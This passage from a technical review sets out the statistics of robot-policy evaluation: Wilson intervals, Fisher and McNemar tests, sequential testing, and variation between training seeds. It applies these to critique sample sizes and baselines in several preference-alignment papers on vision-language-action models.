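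These savings are modest, and an interval 16 points wide is too wide to settle a claim about a five-point gain. Badithela and colleagues also evaluated one policy at a time. Researchers could apply the same correction to a gain by running the old and new policies from each starting position in both settings and using the *difference* in score as $Y_i$ and $f_i$. The simulator would then have to predict where fine-tuning helps, which is harder than predicting which objects are difficult to pick up. This approach would be worth trying because it tests the quantity that papers on preference alignment report.

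### Where simulation is the better test

Simulation suits questions that concern the training method more than the robot, such as whether a preference loss does better than copying the good attempts, or whether the gain holds across ten training seeds. These questions require many repeated tests, which are practical in simulation. Li and colleagues estimate that a single Simpler-Env environment on a consumer graphics card runs seven times faster than the real test, and researchers can run many at once.

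A simulator can also start two policies from exactly the same state, which a person resetting a table can only approximate. This makes comparisons more efficient, since only the starts where one policy succeeds and the other fails reveal a difference. Suppose the rise from 97% to 98% comes from a new policy that succeeds on 2% of starts where the old one failed, and fails on 1% where the old one succeeded. About 2,350 matched starts are then enough to detect the rise, instead of 3,800 episodes per policy. If the new policy never fails where the old one succeeded, about 780 are enough. Readers can make this calculation only if the authors publish the outcome of every trial, which is easy in simulation.

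Other groups can also repeat a simulated test without buying the robot, but the results don't always agree. Fan and colleagues measured OpenVLA at 69.4% on LIBERO, about five points below the baseline in the GRAPE paper and seven below the figure in some others. That spread is larger than GRAPE's gain on the benchmark. Software settings, starting states or the number of episodes might explain it. Whatever the cause, researchers should compare a new policy's score with a baseline run in the same study, not with a number from an earlier paper.

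Yang and colleagues recommend at least 100 episodes per task for claims about single tasks or differences below 10 percentage points. They ran ten per task and treat only the totals over 120 tasks as reliable. A success rate near 50% has a 95% interval of about ±30 points with ten episodes and about ±10 with 100.

Those intervals are for one policy. With 100 episodes per policy, the difference between two policies is uncertain by about ±14 points when success rates are near 50%, or ±8 points near 90%. A hundred episodes per task is therefore a sensible minimum for describing a policy's performance on each task, but too few to establish a ten-point gain on any single task. Pooled over LIBERO's 40 tasks, 100 episodes per task gives 4,000 episodes per policy, which is just enough to distinguish a 97% success rate from 98%.

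## How much a given number of real-robot trials can show

Real-robot trials take far more work than simulated ones, so samples are small. Xia and colleagues ran 20 real trials per policy in each test condition, and many groups run fewer. Twenty trials are enough to show that a policy nearly always works or nearly always fails, but usually too few to distinguish two policies whose true success rates differ by 20 percentage points.

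### The interval around one success rate

Suppose that a policy has a true success rate $p$ and that its trials are independent, with starting positions drawn at random from the same range. The number of successes $s$ in $n$ trials then follows a binomial distribution:

$$P(s)=\binom{n}{s}p^s(1-p)^{n-s}$$

A policy with a true success rate of 70% succeeds in exactly 14 of 20 trials only 19% of the time. It succeeds in 12 or fewer about 23% of the time, and in 16 or more about 24% of the time. Two researchers who test the same policy in 20 trials each could therefore report success rates of 60% and 80%.

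A 95% confidence interval turns one observed count into a range of plausible true rates. The *Wilson interval* contains every value of $p$ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate $\hat p=s/n$, with the standard error calculated from $p$ itself. Solving for the two end points gives

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

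For 14 successes in 20 trials, the Wilson interval runs from 48% to 85%. The simpler textbook formula, $\hat p\pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, is unreliable when the observed success rate is near 0% or 100%. After 20 successes in 20 trials, it gives an interval of zero width, which implies that the policy can never fail, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

### Comparing two policies

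Two overlapping intervals do not show that two policies are equally good, so a comparison needs its own test. *Fisher's exact test* starts from the assumption that the policies are equally good. If they have $K$ successes between them in $n$ trials each, the probability that chance gives the new policy exactly $k$ of those successes is

$$P(k)=\frac{\binom{n}{k}\binom{n}{K-k}}{\binom{2n}{K}}$$

The *p-value* is the total probability of all splits at least as lopsided as the observed one, and researchers conventionally call a difference significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Fisher's test is conservative with small samples because it treats the total $K$ as fixed. *Barnard's test* lets the total vary and finds the shared success rate at which a gap at least as extreme as the observed one is most likely to arise by chance. It uses that probability as the p-value, which is usually a little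 smaller than Fisher's.

*Power* is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. Distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one with 80% power takes about 356 trials per policy. (The formula given earlier for simulated episodes yields 353, and Fisher's test needs about 376.) The table shows what smaller samples can detect.

| Trials per policy | 95% interval after observing 70% | Rise from a true 60% detectable with 80% power |
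|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% to 89% | none |
| 20 | 48% to 85% | about 36 points |
| 50 | 56% to 81% | about 25 points |
| 100 | 60% to 78% | about 18 points |
| 356 | 65% to 75% | 10 points |

With ten trials each, even a flawless policy would not reliably stand out from one that succeeds 60% of the time.

Small samples also exaggerate the gains that reach significance. With 20 trials per policy, no gap below 25 points can be significant under Fisher's test, and the required gap is usually larger. If one policy succeeds 17 times, the other must succeed 10 times or fewer. So if the true gain is 20 points, every significant result overstates it.

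### Block insertion with 20 trials per condition

In the main real-robot experiment by Xia and colleagues, the arm had to pick up a square block and fit it onto a stick. They fine-tuned OpenVLA on 100 demonstrations, then collected 20 attempts in which an operator corrected the robot, and used these for preference training. They tested each policy in the usual setup and in three altered ones, which had the stick in new positions, a brown tablecloth instead of a white one, or a green stick instead of a black one.

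Xia and colleagues report percentages, which convert to the counts below. The p-values are calculations made here with Fisher's test.

| Condition (20 trials per policy) | Base policy | TPO | New method | p, new method against base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual setup | 13 | 15 | 17 | 0.27 |
| Stick moved | 5 | 8 | 11 | 0.11 |
| Different tablecloth | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0.24 |
| Different stick colour | 5 | 9 | 11 | 0.11 |
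| All 80 trials | 25 | 36 | 45 | 0.002 |

In the usual setup, success rose from 65% to 85%. The Wilson intervals are 43% to 82% for the base policy and 64% to 95% for the new one. Combining them gives an interval for the gain that runs from 7 points worse to 44 points better. Barnard's test gives a p-value of about 0.16, so it doesn't show a significant difference either. This result is weak evidence of a gain, but it isn't evidence that the method failed. Even if the true rates were exactly 65% and 85%, an experiment this size would find a significant difference only about one time in five. Detecting the gain reliably would take about 73 trials per policy.

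None of the four conditions passes on its own, but the pooled gain over the base policy does, at 25 points with an interval from 10 to 39. Because three quarters of these trials took place in altered setups, the result supports a gain averaged over the four conditions and is weaker evidence for a gain in the usual condition.

The new method is 11 points ahead of TPO in the pooled trials, with an interval from 4 points worse to 26 points better. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.21 for this gap. The standard *z-test*, which divides the gap by its standard error, gives about 0.15 for the same gap and about 0.001 for the gain over the base policy. By either test, the main experiment establishes the gain over the base policy but not the gain over TPO.

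The appendix has three more real-robot comparisons, two on other tasks and one with a different base model, and the new method leads in all of them. The reported percentages are consistent with 20 trials per policy in each, as in the other comparisons. If that is the number, the totals over all seven comparisons are 102 successes out of 140 for the new method and 85 out of 140 for TPO, and Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.04. Including the appendix trials therefore changes the verdict, so researchers have reason to decide which trials to pool before they see the results.

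In simulation, the mean success rate over four tasks rose from 40.5% to 48.0%. Xia and colleagues write that they ran "50 trials under three unseen seeds" for each task, which could mean 50 trials in total or 50 for each seed. The seeds apply to testing, not training. If there were 50 trials per task, successes rose from 81 to 96 out of 200 (p ≈ 0.16). If there were 150, they rose from 243 to 288 out of 600 (p ≈ 0.01).

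The printed percentages suggest 50 trials per rate. In 50 trials, each success adds two percentage points, so every rate must be even, and all 28 rates in the table (seven policies on four tasks) are. With 150 trials, only about a third would be even. The simulated gain of 7.5 points could therefore easily be due to chance.

The GRAPE paper ran 300 real trials per policy, which supports a firmer conclusion. Successes rose from 97 to 151, a gain of 18 percentage points, with an interval from 10 to 26 and a p-value below 0.0001. The lead over the step-by-step DPO version, which succeeded 118 times, is also statistically significant, with a p-value of about 0.009. But the in-domain gain on the real robot, from 18 to 27 successes, is based on only 40 trials per policy. It is borderline, with a p-value of 0.07 from Fisher's test and 0.04 from the z-test. All these calculations assume that trials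 are independent, although trials of the same task may succeed or fail together, and the results apply to one trained copy of each policy.

### How many trials researchers run

Small samples are normal in this field. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026), which introduces a public benchmark for real robots, surveyed 13 papers on real-robot policies from 2023 to 2025. Most ran 10 to 20 trials per task and policy, and none reported confidence intervals or a paired test. OpenVLA and π0 each had about ten real trials per task. Some of these papers still ran many trials in total. RT-2, a Google policy, had about 6,000, so a claim about its average over many tasks can be sound even if a claim about any one task is not.

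Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, counted trials in 113 papers on robot hands with several fingers. Of these papers, 89 included a real-robot experiment, and 19 of the 89 gave no number of trials. Another 39 gave a number for each task or condition, most commonly 10, with a median of 15. Most of the rest gave only a total. Abuelsamen used a language model to help extract the data and warns that some numbers recorded as missing may have been overlooked. Many of these policies learned by trial and error in simulation, so the survey describes a neighbouring field more than preference alignment. Abuelsamen also concludes that 20 trials per policy are too few to distinguish success rates 20 points apart.

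Toyota Research Institute used much larger samples in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), which tested whether training a policy on many tasks first makes it better at a particular one. The researchers ran 50 real trials and usually 200 simulated ones for each combination of task, policy and condition, or about 1,800 real trials in total. They aimed for tasks with success rates near 50%, which leave room for a policy to do better or worse. Their charts show a probability distribution for each success rate and mark which policies' success rates differed significantly.

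The broadly trained policy beat the single-task policies both in simulation and on the real robot when results were pooled over the tasks that the first stage of training had covered. On individual tasks under normal conditions, it was significantly better on two of three real tasks and three of 16 simulated ones, and significantly worse on one simulated task. The other 12 simulated comparisons remained undecided after 200 trials per policy. Some of those policies may be equally good, but others probably differ by too little for 200 trials to detect. The intervals don't account for variation between training runs.

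### Getting more from each trial

Matched starts can reduce the number of trials needed on a real robot, as they do in simulation. The usual test for matched results is *McNemar's test*. If the new policy alone succeeds on $b$ starts and the old one alone on $c$, the test calculates how likely a split at least as uneven as $b$ to $c$ would be if each of those starts were a coin toss. Suppose success rises from 60% to 70% because the new policy alone succeeds on 15% of starts and the old one alone on 5%. About 155 matched pairs are then enough, compared with 356 trials per policy without matching. Matching doesn't reduce the number of trials needed if the starting position has no influence on the outcome.

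Abuelsamen proposes 57 matched pairs for detecting a 20-point difference. This assumes that the two policies have different outcomes on 30% of starts, a figure that Abuelsamen says the literature does not report. Matching would not make the block-insertion result in the usual setup statistically significant, even if all policies shared the same 20 distinct starts. The new method had four more successes than the base policy. In the best case, it succeeded on four starts where the base policy failed and matched the base policy on the rest, which gives a p-value of 0.125.

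Researchers can also stop early when the answer is clear, provided that they use a test designed for it. With an ordinary test, running a few more trials after a disappointing result and testing again makes a false positive more likely. Testing after each of five equal batches and stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 produces a false positive about 14% of the time, not 5%. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, developed a *sequential test* called STEP that lets researchers check the results after every pair of trials. They first set a maximum number of trials. For each possible tally, STEP specifies whether to stop in favour of one policy or continue, and these rules keep the risk of a false positive over the whole sequence below the chosen level. A large difference between the policies ends the test quickly, while a small one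 may still be unresolved at the maximum. STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests.

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended the idea to graded scores, which give partial credit for completing part of a task. Their method, N-SCORE, updates a measure of evidence $X$ after each pair of trials:

$$X_n=X_{n-1}\,\big[1+\xi_n\,(r_{\text{new},n}-r_{\text{old},n})\big],\qquad X_0=1$$

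The scores $r$ and the step size $\xi_n$ all lie between 0 and 1, and $\xi_n$ may depend only on earlier trials. If the new policy is no better, $X$ does not grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Researchers can therefore stop and declare an improvement as soon as $X$ reaches 20. For example, with $\xi$ fixed at 0.5, each pair in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies $X$ by 1.5, and eight such pairs in a row bring it to about 25.6.

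Snyder, Badithela and colleagues replayed the Toyota results to see how soon each test would have reached a decision. On the real robot, the limit was 50 trials per policy.

| Real task | Success or failure only (STEP) | Graded score (N-SCORE) |
|---|---|---|
| Set up breakfast | 15 | 12 |
| Clear a counter | 23 | 16 |
| Cut an apple | no decision | 29 |
| Clean up litter | no decision | 36 |
| Fit a bicycle rotor | no decision | no decision |
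| Total for both policies | 376 | 286 |

Running every trial would have taken 500, so the graded score saved 43% and STEP 25%. In simulation, the graded score saved 70%.

However, a policy can get a higher graded score while completing the task less often. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* describes a pancake task in which one policy flipped the pancake in all 23 trials but completed the task in four. Another flipped it in 16 of 17 trials and completed the task in 11. A score that gave most of its credit for early steps would rank the first policy higher. A paper can use a graded score to show that preference training helps the robot get further, but it should still report completed tasks.

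Completion times can also help distinguish policies. Arkhangelskiy compared the full distributions of completion times for four policies moving objects between bins. With 25 to 30 trials per object, this test separated two pairs of similar policies that success within 30 or 60 seconds could not reliably separate. But the test detects any difference between the distributions, even when neither policy is better overall. In both pairs, one policy led at short times but fell behind over the full time limit. A claim of improvement would therefore need another measure to show which policy is better.

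### Blinding, random order and fixed criteria

A small p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation for a difference, but it doesn't show that training caused it. One policy in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* folded a shirt in 13 of 20 trials. After a reorganisation of the lab, it failed all eight trials from the same starting positions. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.002, and the difference was real, but nobody had changed the policy. If a group had tested its new policy before the reorganisation and its baseline after it, training would have seemed to produce a large benefit.

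Smaller changes also affect results. In Arkhangelskiy's experiments, swapping the bins relative to the camera changed one policy's completion rate by 22 points, more than the gap between that policy and the one closest to it in performance. Researchers can guard against this by running the policies in random order within one session, so that changes in light, camera position or wear affect both policies. In Arkhangelskiy's setup, software chose the next policy at random. The operator did not know which one was running and could intervene only to stop the robot for safety.

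*Blinding* the operator in this way also removes a source of bias, since the operator decides how carefully to reset the objects, when to give up on a trial and whether a doubtful result counts. Xia and colleagues state that all methods had the same experimental setup, but do not describe blinding or the order of trials.

Trials with unclear outcomes are common enough to matter. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* describes a robot that poured ice into a sink, hesitated, and then tipped the cup over while putting it down. Of three coauthors who watched, two considered the trial a failure and one a success. In a set of 20 trials, one such decision changes the success rate by five percentage points. The paper recommends writing detailed criteria in advance and having someone who didn't write them score the trials, because a second person is more likely to notice ambiguities in the wording.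 The evaluation plan should also fix the number of trials, or the stopping rule, and the main comparison, including which conditions to pool.

### Whether careful planning can replace more trials

Some researchers defend small samples. In *HABIT*, a dataset of robots working alongside people, Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran 20 trials for each combination of task, policy and type of training data, and reported no error bars. They argue that planning the trials to cover representative situations, instead of sampling at random, reduces the noise, and that the cost of more trials makes a formal estimate of variance impractical.

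The first reason is partly right. Suppose there are $m$ starting positions, with true success rates $p_i$ and an average of $p$. The variance of a single trial from a random start has two parts:

$$p(1-p)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}p_i(1-p_i)+\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(p_i-p)^2$$

Variation in a measured success rate comes partly from chance within each starting position and partly from differences between starting positions. Running the same number of trials from every position removes the second part, which can be large. In the shirt-folding experiment before the reorganisation, two policies always succeeded from three of the five starting positions and mostly failed from a fourth.

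For example, a policy might have true success rates of 100%, 100%, 100%, 60% and 20% from five different starts. With 20 trials from random starts, the 95% margin of error on its average success rate is about ±19 points. Running four trials from each start reduces this to about ±12. For the difference between two such policies, the margin falls substantially, from about ±26 to ±18 points, but a ten-point gain is still well within it. If all starts are equally hard, running the same number of trials from each doesn't reduce the margin at all.

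*HABIT* reports that a policy first trained on other tasks from the dataset reached 60% on a shelf-cleaning task, while direct fine-tuning never exceeded 45%. If each figure comes from 20 trials, the policies succeeded 12 and 9 times, and Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.53. The 15-point gap would be within the margin of error even with the reduced noise of the illustration. Song and colleagues could measure how much their planning helped by repeating trials from each start and publishing the outcomes. If a policy nearly always gives the same result from the same start, 20 well-chosen trials measure its performance in those 20 situations with little noise, though they may be less informative about others.

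The second reason does not justify leaving out error bars, since calculating a Wilson interval requires no extra trials. If planning has reduced the noise, the interval will be wider than necessary, which is a safe error.

Running more trials takes time and labor, but that doesn't always rule out larger samples. At one minute per trial, 356 trials for each of two policies would take about 12 hours, not counting repairs and scoring. Xia and colleagues ran 320 trials on block insertion, divided among four policies and four conditions. Testing only two policies in the usual setup would have allowed 160 trials per policy, enough to detect a rise from 65% to 79% with 80% power.

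## Variation between training runs, tasks and starting positions

Running more trials of a trained policy gives a better estimate of that policy's success rate. But papers on preference alignment usually claim that their training method produces better policies, and testing this broader claim requires repeating the training with several seeds.

In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) measured how much policies can differ when only the training seed changes, using a low-cost arm that had to put a green ball in a basket. Cowling trained four copies of SmolVLA, a small VLA, on the same 50 demonstrations. From the same ten starting positions, they succeeded 3, 9, 3 and 6 times (p ≈ 0.02). A group that trained only one copy could have reported a success rate of 30% or 90%. With 200 demonstrations, the copies differed mainly in how often the arm moved at all. It never left its starting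 pose in 8, 7, 4 and 0 of ten trials.

Training variation is sometimes smaller. Cowling found no detectable difference between copies of π0.5, although ten trials per copy would reveal only a large one. In simulation, *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026) reports five training runs each for a new method and its baseline, with standard deviations of at most 0.7 points. None of these policies had preference training, so neither result shows how much a DPO-trained policy varies, and researchers have to measure that for their own method.

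### Sources of variation in a measured gain

The seed is only one source of variation. A different operator, or another day's trials, would produce different preference pairs. The gain also differs between tasks, and each trial adds its own chance. If these sources act independently, the variance of a measured gain $\hat g$ is roughly

$$\text{Var}(\hat g)\approx\frac{\sigma_D^2}{D}+\frac{\sigma_S^2}{S}+\frac{\sigma_K^2}{K}+\frac{2p(1-p)}{N}$$

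Here $D$ is the number of separately collected preference datasets, $S$ the number of training runs per method, $K$ the number of tasks and $N$ the total number of trials per method. Each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true gain across datasets, runs or tasks, and $p$ is a typical success rate. Suppose $p$ is 80% and the standard deviations are 3 points across datasets, 5 across runs and 6 across tasks.

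| Datasets | Training runs | Tasks | Trials per method | Standard error of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 300 | 7.3 points |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 3,000 | 6.6 points |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 300 | 6.1 points |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 300 | 5.6 points |
| 3 | 3 | 12 | 300 | 5.0 points |

In this example, dividing the original 300 trials among three training runs helps more than running ten times as many trials of one policy. (If the claim covers only the four tasks tested, the task term drops out.)

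The choice of *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the policy from some point in training, can also bias the result, as it did when the RoboMimic study reported each policy's highest score. Choosing by prediction error on unused demonstrations avoids this bias, but Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, found that a lower error did not predict more success among policies trained on the same demonstrations. The four SmolVLA copies trained on 200 demonstrations had errors within about 1% of each other, even though one always moved the arm and another did so in only two of ten trials. It is safer to fix the checkpoint in advance, as Cowling did by always testing the last one, or to choose it using some robot trials and report the results of new ones.

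### Clustered trials and matched starts

Trials that share a starting position, a scene or a trained policy tend to succeed or fail together. If $n$ trials come in clusters of $m$, and two trials from the same cluster have correlation $\rho$, they carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent trials. Cowling's repeat tests give an idea of $\rho$ for starting positions. When the same policy tried the same position again, it succeeded in 39 of 56 cases after a success and 23 of 44 after a failure, which is a correlation of about 0.18. (Part of this probably reflects differences between policies.) With that correlation, 100 trials made up of ten repeats from ten positions are worth about 38 independent trials for a claim about new positions.

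Trials from the same training run also form a cluster. If the success rate is 80% and the standard deviation between runs is 5 percentage points, 100 trials of one policy provide about as much information about the method as 39 independent trials. More trials of that policy can never raise this number above 64.

The usual remedy is to analyse whole clusters. Arkhangelskiy resamples complete episodes with replacement and recalculates the result each time to get an interval. Each episode contains several attempts to move an object, and treating those attempts as independent would make the interval too narrow. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), which simulates a factory where each job starts from the state left by earlier ones, likewise recommends using the whole run as the unit of analysis. It also warns that corrections for clustering can be unreliable with few runs, which matters for studies with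 only three training seeds.

McNemar's test is the appropriate test when policies are run from matched starting positions. The number of pairs it requires depends on how often one policy succeeds and the other fails. Cowling compared two sets of π0.5 policies that succeeded in 33 and 34 of 50 matched trials. In 19 of those trials (38%), one succeeded and the other failed. At that rate, detecting a 20-point difference in success rate would take about 73 pairs, more than the 57 that Abuelsamen proposes.

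McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) describes an experiment that breaks this assumption because it runs three pairs of trials per scene. The paper therefore calculates its main intervals by resampling scenes with all three pairs kept together, and treats McNemar p-values as secondary.

### FlowPRO's replication

The FlowPRO study of June 2026 has the strongest replication found for a preference-aligned policy on real robots. Wu and colleagues compared five training methods on four two-armed tasks: packing cosmetics, capping a pen, inserting a USB plug and filling a pencil case. They started from two base policies, π0 and π0.5, trained each combination with three seeds and report 100 real trials per seed. That makes 12,000 trials, or about 109 hours of robot motion based on the reported completion times, not counting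 any resets.

To combine the results, they used the *Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test*, which compares two methods within each combination of task and base policy and then adds up the evidence. The comparison with TPO works as follows:

1. Count the successes and failures of both methods in each of the eight combinations. For packing cosmetics with π0, the new method has 99 successes in 100 trials and TPO has 92.
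2. Assume that the methods are equally good there. Each should then have half of the 191 successes, or 95.5, so the new method has an excess of 3.5.
3. Calculate how much this excess would vary by chance. Its variance is 191 × 9 / 796, or about 2.16, where 9 is the total number of failures.
4. Add up the excesses and the variances over all eight combinations, which gives 19 and 23.7.
5. Square the total excess and divide by the total variance.

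$$\chi^2=\frac{\left(\sum_k (a_k-E_k)\right)^2}{\sum_k V_k}=\frac{19^2}{23.7}\approx 15.2$$

In combination $k$, $a_k$ is the new method's number of successes, $E_k$ is the number expected if the methods are equal, and $V_k$ is the variance. A value this large has a one-sided p-value of about 0.00005, far below the 0.0125 threshold that Wu and colleagues set to allow for four comparisons. The test compares methods only within each combination, so differences in task difficulty do not distort it.

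Wu and colleagues pooled the three seeds before running the test, so it treats every trial as independent even though many share a trained policy. It also uses 100 trials per combination, although three seeds with 100 trials each should give 300. If there were 300, the test understates the evidence from individual trials.

The advantage over TPO also holds in a rougher calculation that treats each task as one observation and therefore does not assume that trials within a task are independent. Averaged over the two base policies, the gains on the four tasks are 5.5, 5.0, 4.5 and 4.0 points. Their mean is 4.75 points with a standard error of 0.32, and a t-test gives a p-value of about 0.0007.

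The seeds vary only part of the training procedure, namely the order of the data and the initial values of some parameters. All methods start from the same fine-tuned checkpoint. Wu and colleagues list a single number of preference pairs for each task and round, so the three runs probably used the same pairs. The runs therefore show how repeatable the preference training is from that checkpoint, but not how much the result would change with new demonstrations or another operator's corrections.

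### Checking the spread between seeds

Readers can check a printed standard deviation between seeds against the variation that sampling alone would produce. With $n$ independent trials per seed, the expected standard deviation is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\sigma_{\text{train}}^2}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{train}}$ is the true standard deviation between training runs. If the printed value is well above $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, the runs probably differ. Cowling's four SmolVLA copies with 50 demonstrations have a standard deviation of 29 points, while sampling alone would give 16. If the two values are close, the data show no training variation. In *Reverse to Advance* (2026), three policies moved a cylinder successfully in 85%, 82.5% and 92.5% of 40 simulated trials. Their standard deviation is 5.2 points and the sampling value is 5.4.

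A printed value can also fall below the sampling value. For one FlowPRO baseline with 88% success, 100 independent trials per seed should give a standard deviation of about 3.2 points even if every training run produced an equally good policy, but FlowPRO prints 1.3. The printed value is below the sampling value in 33 of the 40 combinations of method, task and base policy. On average, the printed variance is 57% of the sampling variance.

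Chance explains part of this. A standard deviation from three seeds is very uncertain and falls below the true value about 63% of the time, so about 25 of the 40 would fall below the sampling value by chance.

The standard deviation formula may explain more. The usual estimate from three numbers divides the sum of squares by two. Dividing by three gives a smaller result, and about 31 of the 40 would then fall below the sampling value by chance. *HIVE-Bench* (2026) divides by three. It reports a standard deviation of 1.74 points for three runs at 28.22%, 32.28% and 29.11%, where the usual formula gives 2.13.

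Fixed starting positions can also make results from different training seeds look more alike, since every policy then meets the same easy and hard cases. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) reports results from three training runs tested on fixed tasks and evaluation seeds. On LIBERO's Long suite, one model scored 90.4%, 90.8% and 90.0%, a standard deviation of 0.4 points. Judging by these rates, each run probably had 500 trials, for which independent sampling would give a standard deviation of 1.3 points. Wu and colleagues placed objects in fixed, marked regions and varied the exact position within them, which could have a similar but weaker effect.

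None of this fully explains the 1.3. With 100 trials per seed, every success rate is a whole percentage, and no three whole numbers have a standard deviation that rounds to 1.3 under either formula. The number of trials per seed or the calculation may differ from the paper's description. Publishing the count for each seed would settle the question. The gain over TPO does not depend on the printed standard deviations, because the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test does not use them, but they are poor evidence that FlowPRO's training varies little from run to run.

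### Three equal counts in CrossVLA

The most extreme case is in Liu (2026), *CrossVLA*, where a DPO-trained version of OpenVLA succeeded in exactly 38 of 50 trials on LIBERO's Object suite with each of three seeds. Liu describes this as zero variance and says it rules out a lucky seed. If the trials were independent and the true success rate were 76%, three equal counts would occur about 1% of the time, and the chance of seeing them in at least one of the four suites Liu tested would be about 4%. The match could be a coincidence, or the seeds may have produced similar starting states. Either way, the success rate is still uncertain, with a Wilson interval of 69% to 82% for 114 successes in 150 trials.

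The earlier description of these as training seeds is incorrect. According to the paper's footnotes, Liu trained one policy per suite and changed only the simulator's seed for each test, so the three counts don't measure variation between training runs.

The same problem affects Liu's comparison of LoRA and DoRA, two ways to fine-tune a small number of parameters. The LoRA policy scored 62% with one seed and averaged 75% with the other two, which Liu interprets as a sign that LoRA is less stable than DoRA. But these are also repeat tests of a single trained policy, and a 13-point difference between one set of 50 trials and another of 100 could easily be due to chance.

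Liu did not retrain the baseline either, but tested the OpenVLA team's released checkpoints with one seed and 50 trials per suite. DPO raised the average success rate from 62.75% to 73.2%, and a rough 95% interval for the gain runs from 3 to 18 points. The exact counts are uncertain because one baseline rate, 53%, cannot come from 50 trials. These results are reasonable evidence that Liu's DPO-trained policies beat the released ones in this test setup, but they don't show how often another run of the same training would do so.

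For π0.5, Liu reports a mean gain of 1.15 points over the success rates published by the model's developers. But Liu also tested the base policy with the same seed and number of trials, and it scored 100%, 98%, 100% and 94% on the four suites. The DPO-trained version had the same four scores, so it showed no gain over the baseline measured in the same study.

Other papers also use "seed" in different senses. *StructRL* (2026) presents three evaluation runs as a test of robustness across seeds but doesn't mention new training runs. In *In-Context VLA* (2026), a seed changes both the training and the starting positions, so the reported variation combines the two. *When to Switch* (2026) describes three training runs of its own method but apparently only one of the baseline. If that baseline run was unusually poor, it could create a false gain, and retraining only the new method wouldn't reveal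 the problem.

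## What the aligned policy is compared with

Even when the baseline run is typical, the interpretation of a gain depends on which policy is the baseline, because preference alignment usually changes several things at once. Researchers use a new loss, train the policy on new data and for longer, and often change the mix of old and new recordings in each training batch. Each kind of baseline rules out some of these changes as explanations for the gain.

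| Baseline | What a gain over it shows | What else could explain the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched base policy | The whole procedure helped | New data or longer training, without any help from the preference loss |
| Positive-only control | Something beyond copying the new good behaviour helped | Extra terms in the loss that have nothing to do with preferences |
| Rival preference loss | One way of using the pairs beat another | More careful tuning of the winner |
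| Reward-based method | Comparing behaviours worked better than scoring them | Poor scores, or more careful tuning of the winner |
| Stronger supervised recipe | Preference training beat better imitation | Differences in the model or its inputs |

### Why beating the base policy is not enough

*RedFlow* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained policies to avoid their own poor movements and to favour better ones recorded in similar situations. On three real two-armed tasks, with 100 trials each, average success rose from 56.7% to 74.7%. On the robot, the trained policy was compared only with the base policy, which had not trained on the recorded trials, so part of the gain might have come from simply copying the better movements.

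The simulated experiments suggest that about half of the gain could come from copying the recorded movements, with more weight on the better ones. On three LIBERO suites, the base policy averaged 57.9% success, a version that did only this weighted copying averaged 65.7%, and the full method averaged 72.5%.

Corrections can also help without any preference loss. In *FlowCorrect* (Welte, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a person nudges the arm during a trial, and a small add-on network learns to produce the corrected movement while the original network stays frozen. *FlowCorrect* reports 80% success on cases where the original policy had failed. Some of those cases might have succeeded on a second try anyway, as about half of failed cases did in Cowling's repeat tests.

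A positive-only control splits the gain into two parts:

$$p_{\text{aligned}}-p_{\text{base}}=\underbrace{(p_{\text{copy}}-p_{\text{base}})}_{\text{new data and training}}+\underbrace{(p_{\text{aligned}}-p_{\text{copy}})}_{\text{preference loss}}$$

Here $p_{\text{copy}}$ is the control's success rate. The labels are correct only if the control starts from the same policy, copies the same good examples in the same proportions, trains for as long, and receives as much tuning as the aligned policy.

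The new data can contribute nothing to the improvement. In the block-insertion experiment, Xia and colleagues also tested a policy that copied the new trials. It succeeded in 22 of 80 test trials, compared with 25 for the base policy, 36 for TPO and 45 for their own method. Taken at face value, these results mean that the preference methods produced the entire improvement.

But this control was probably weak. It is described as copying whole trials in which an operator had stepped in, apparently including the robot's mistakes just before each takeover. Their own method drew a quarter of each batch from human corrections, and they do not say that the control did the same. In simulation, they also tested Sirius, a copying method that gives corrections more weight. Sirius averaged 39.5%, compared with 40.5% for the base policy and 48% for their method. This comparison is stronger evidence for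 the preference loss, but they did not test Sirius on the robot.

### FlowPRO's positive-only control

Wu and colleagues built a positive-only control, DAgger-Buffered, to separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the data. Their weakest baseline was DAgger, an established method that adds human corrections to the original demonstrations and trains the policy to imitate all of them. This dilutes the corrections. In the first round of packing cosmetics, there were 40 corrections and 773 demonstrations, so fewer than 5% of the recordings were new. FlowPRO instead draws 80% of each batch from the new data in the first round and 70% in later rounds. DAgger-Buffered imitates the corrections in those same proportions.

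The averages below cover four tasks and two base policies. They are calculated here from the printed success rates.

| Method | Mean success | FlowPRO's mean lead | Range of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | 84.1% | 11.9 points | 8 to 15 |
| Positive-only control | 89.25% | 6.75 points | 4 to 9 |
| TPO, as adapted by Wu and colleagues | 91.25% | 4.75 points | 3 to 7 |
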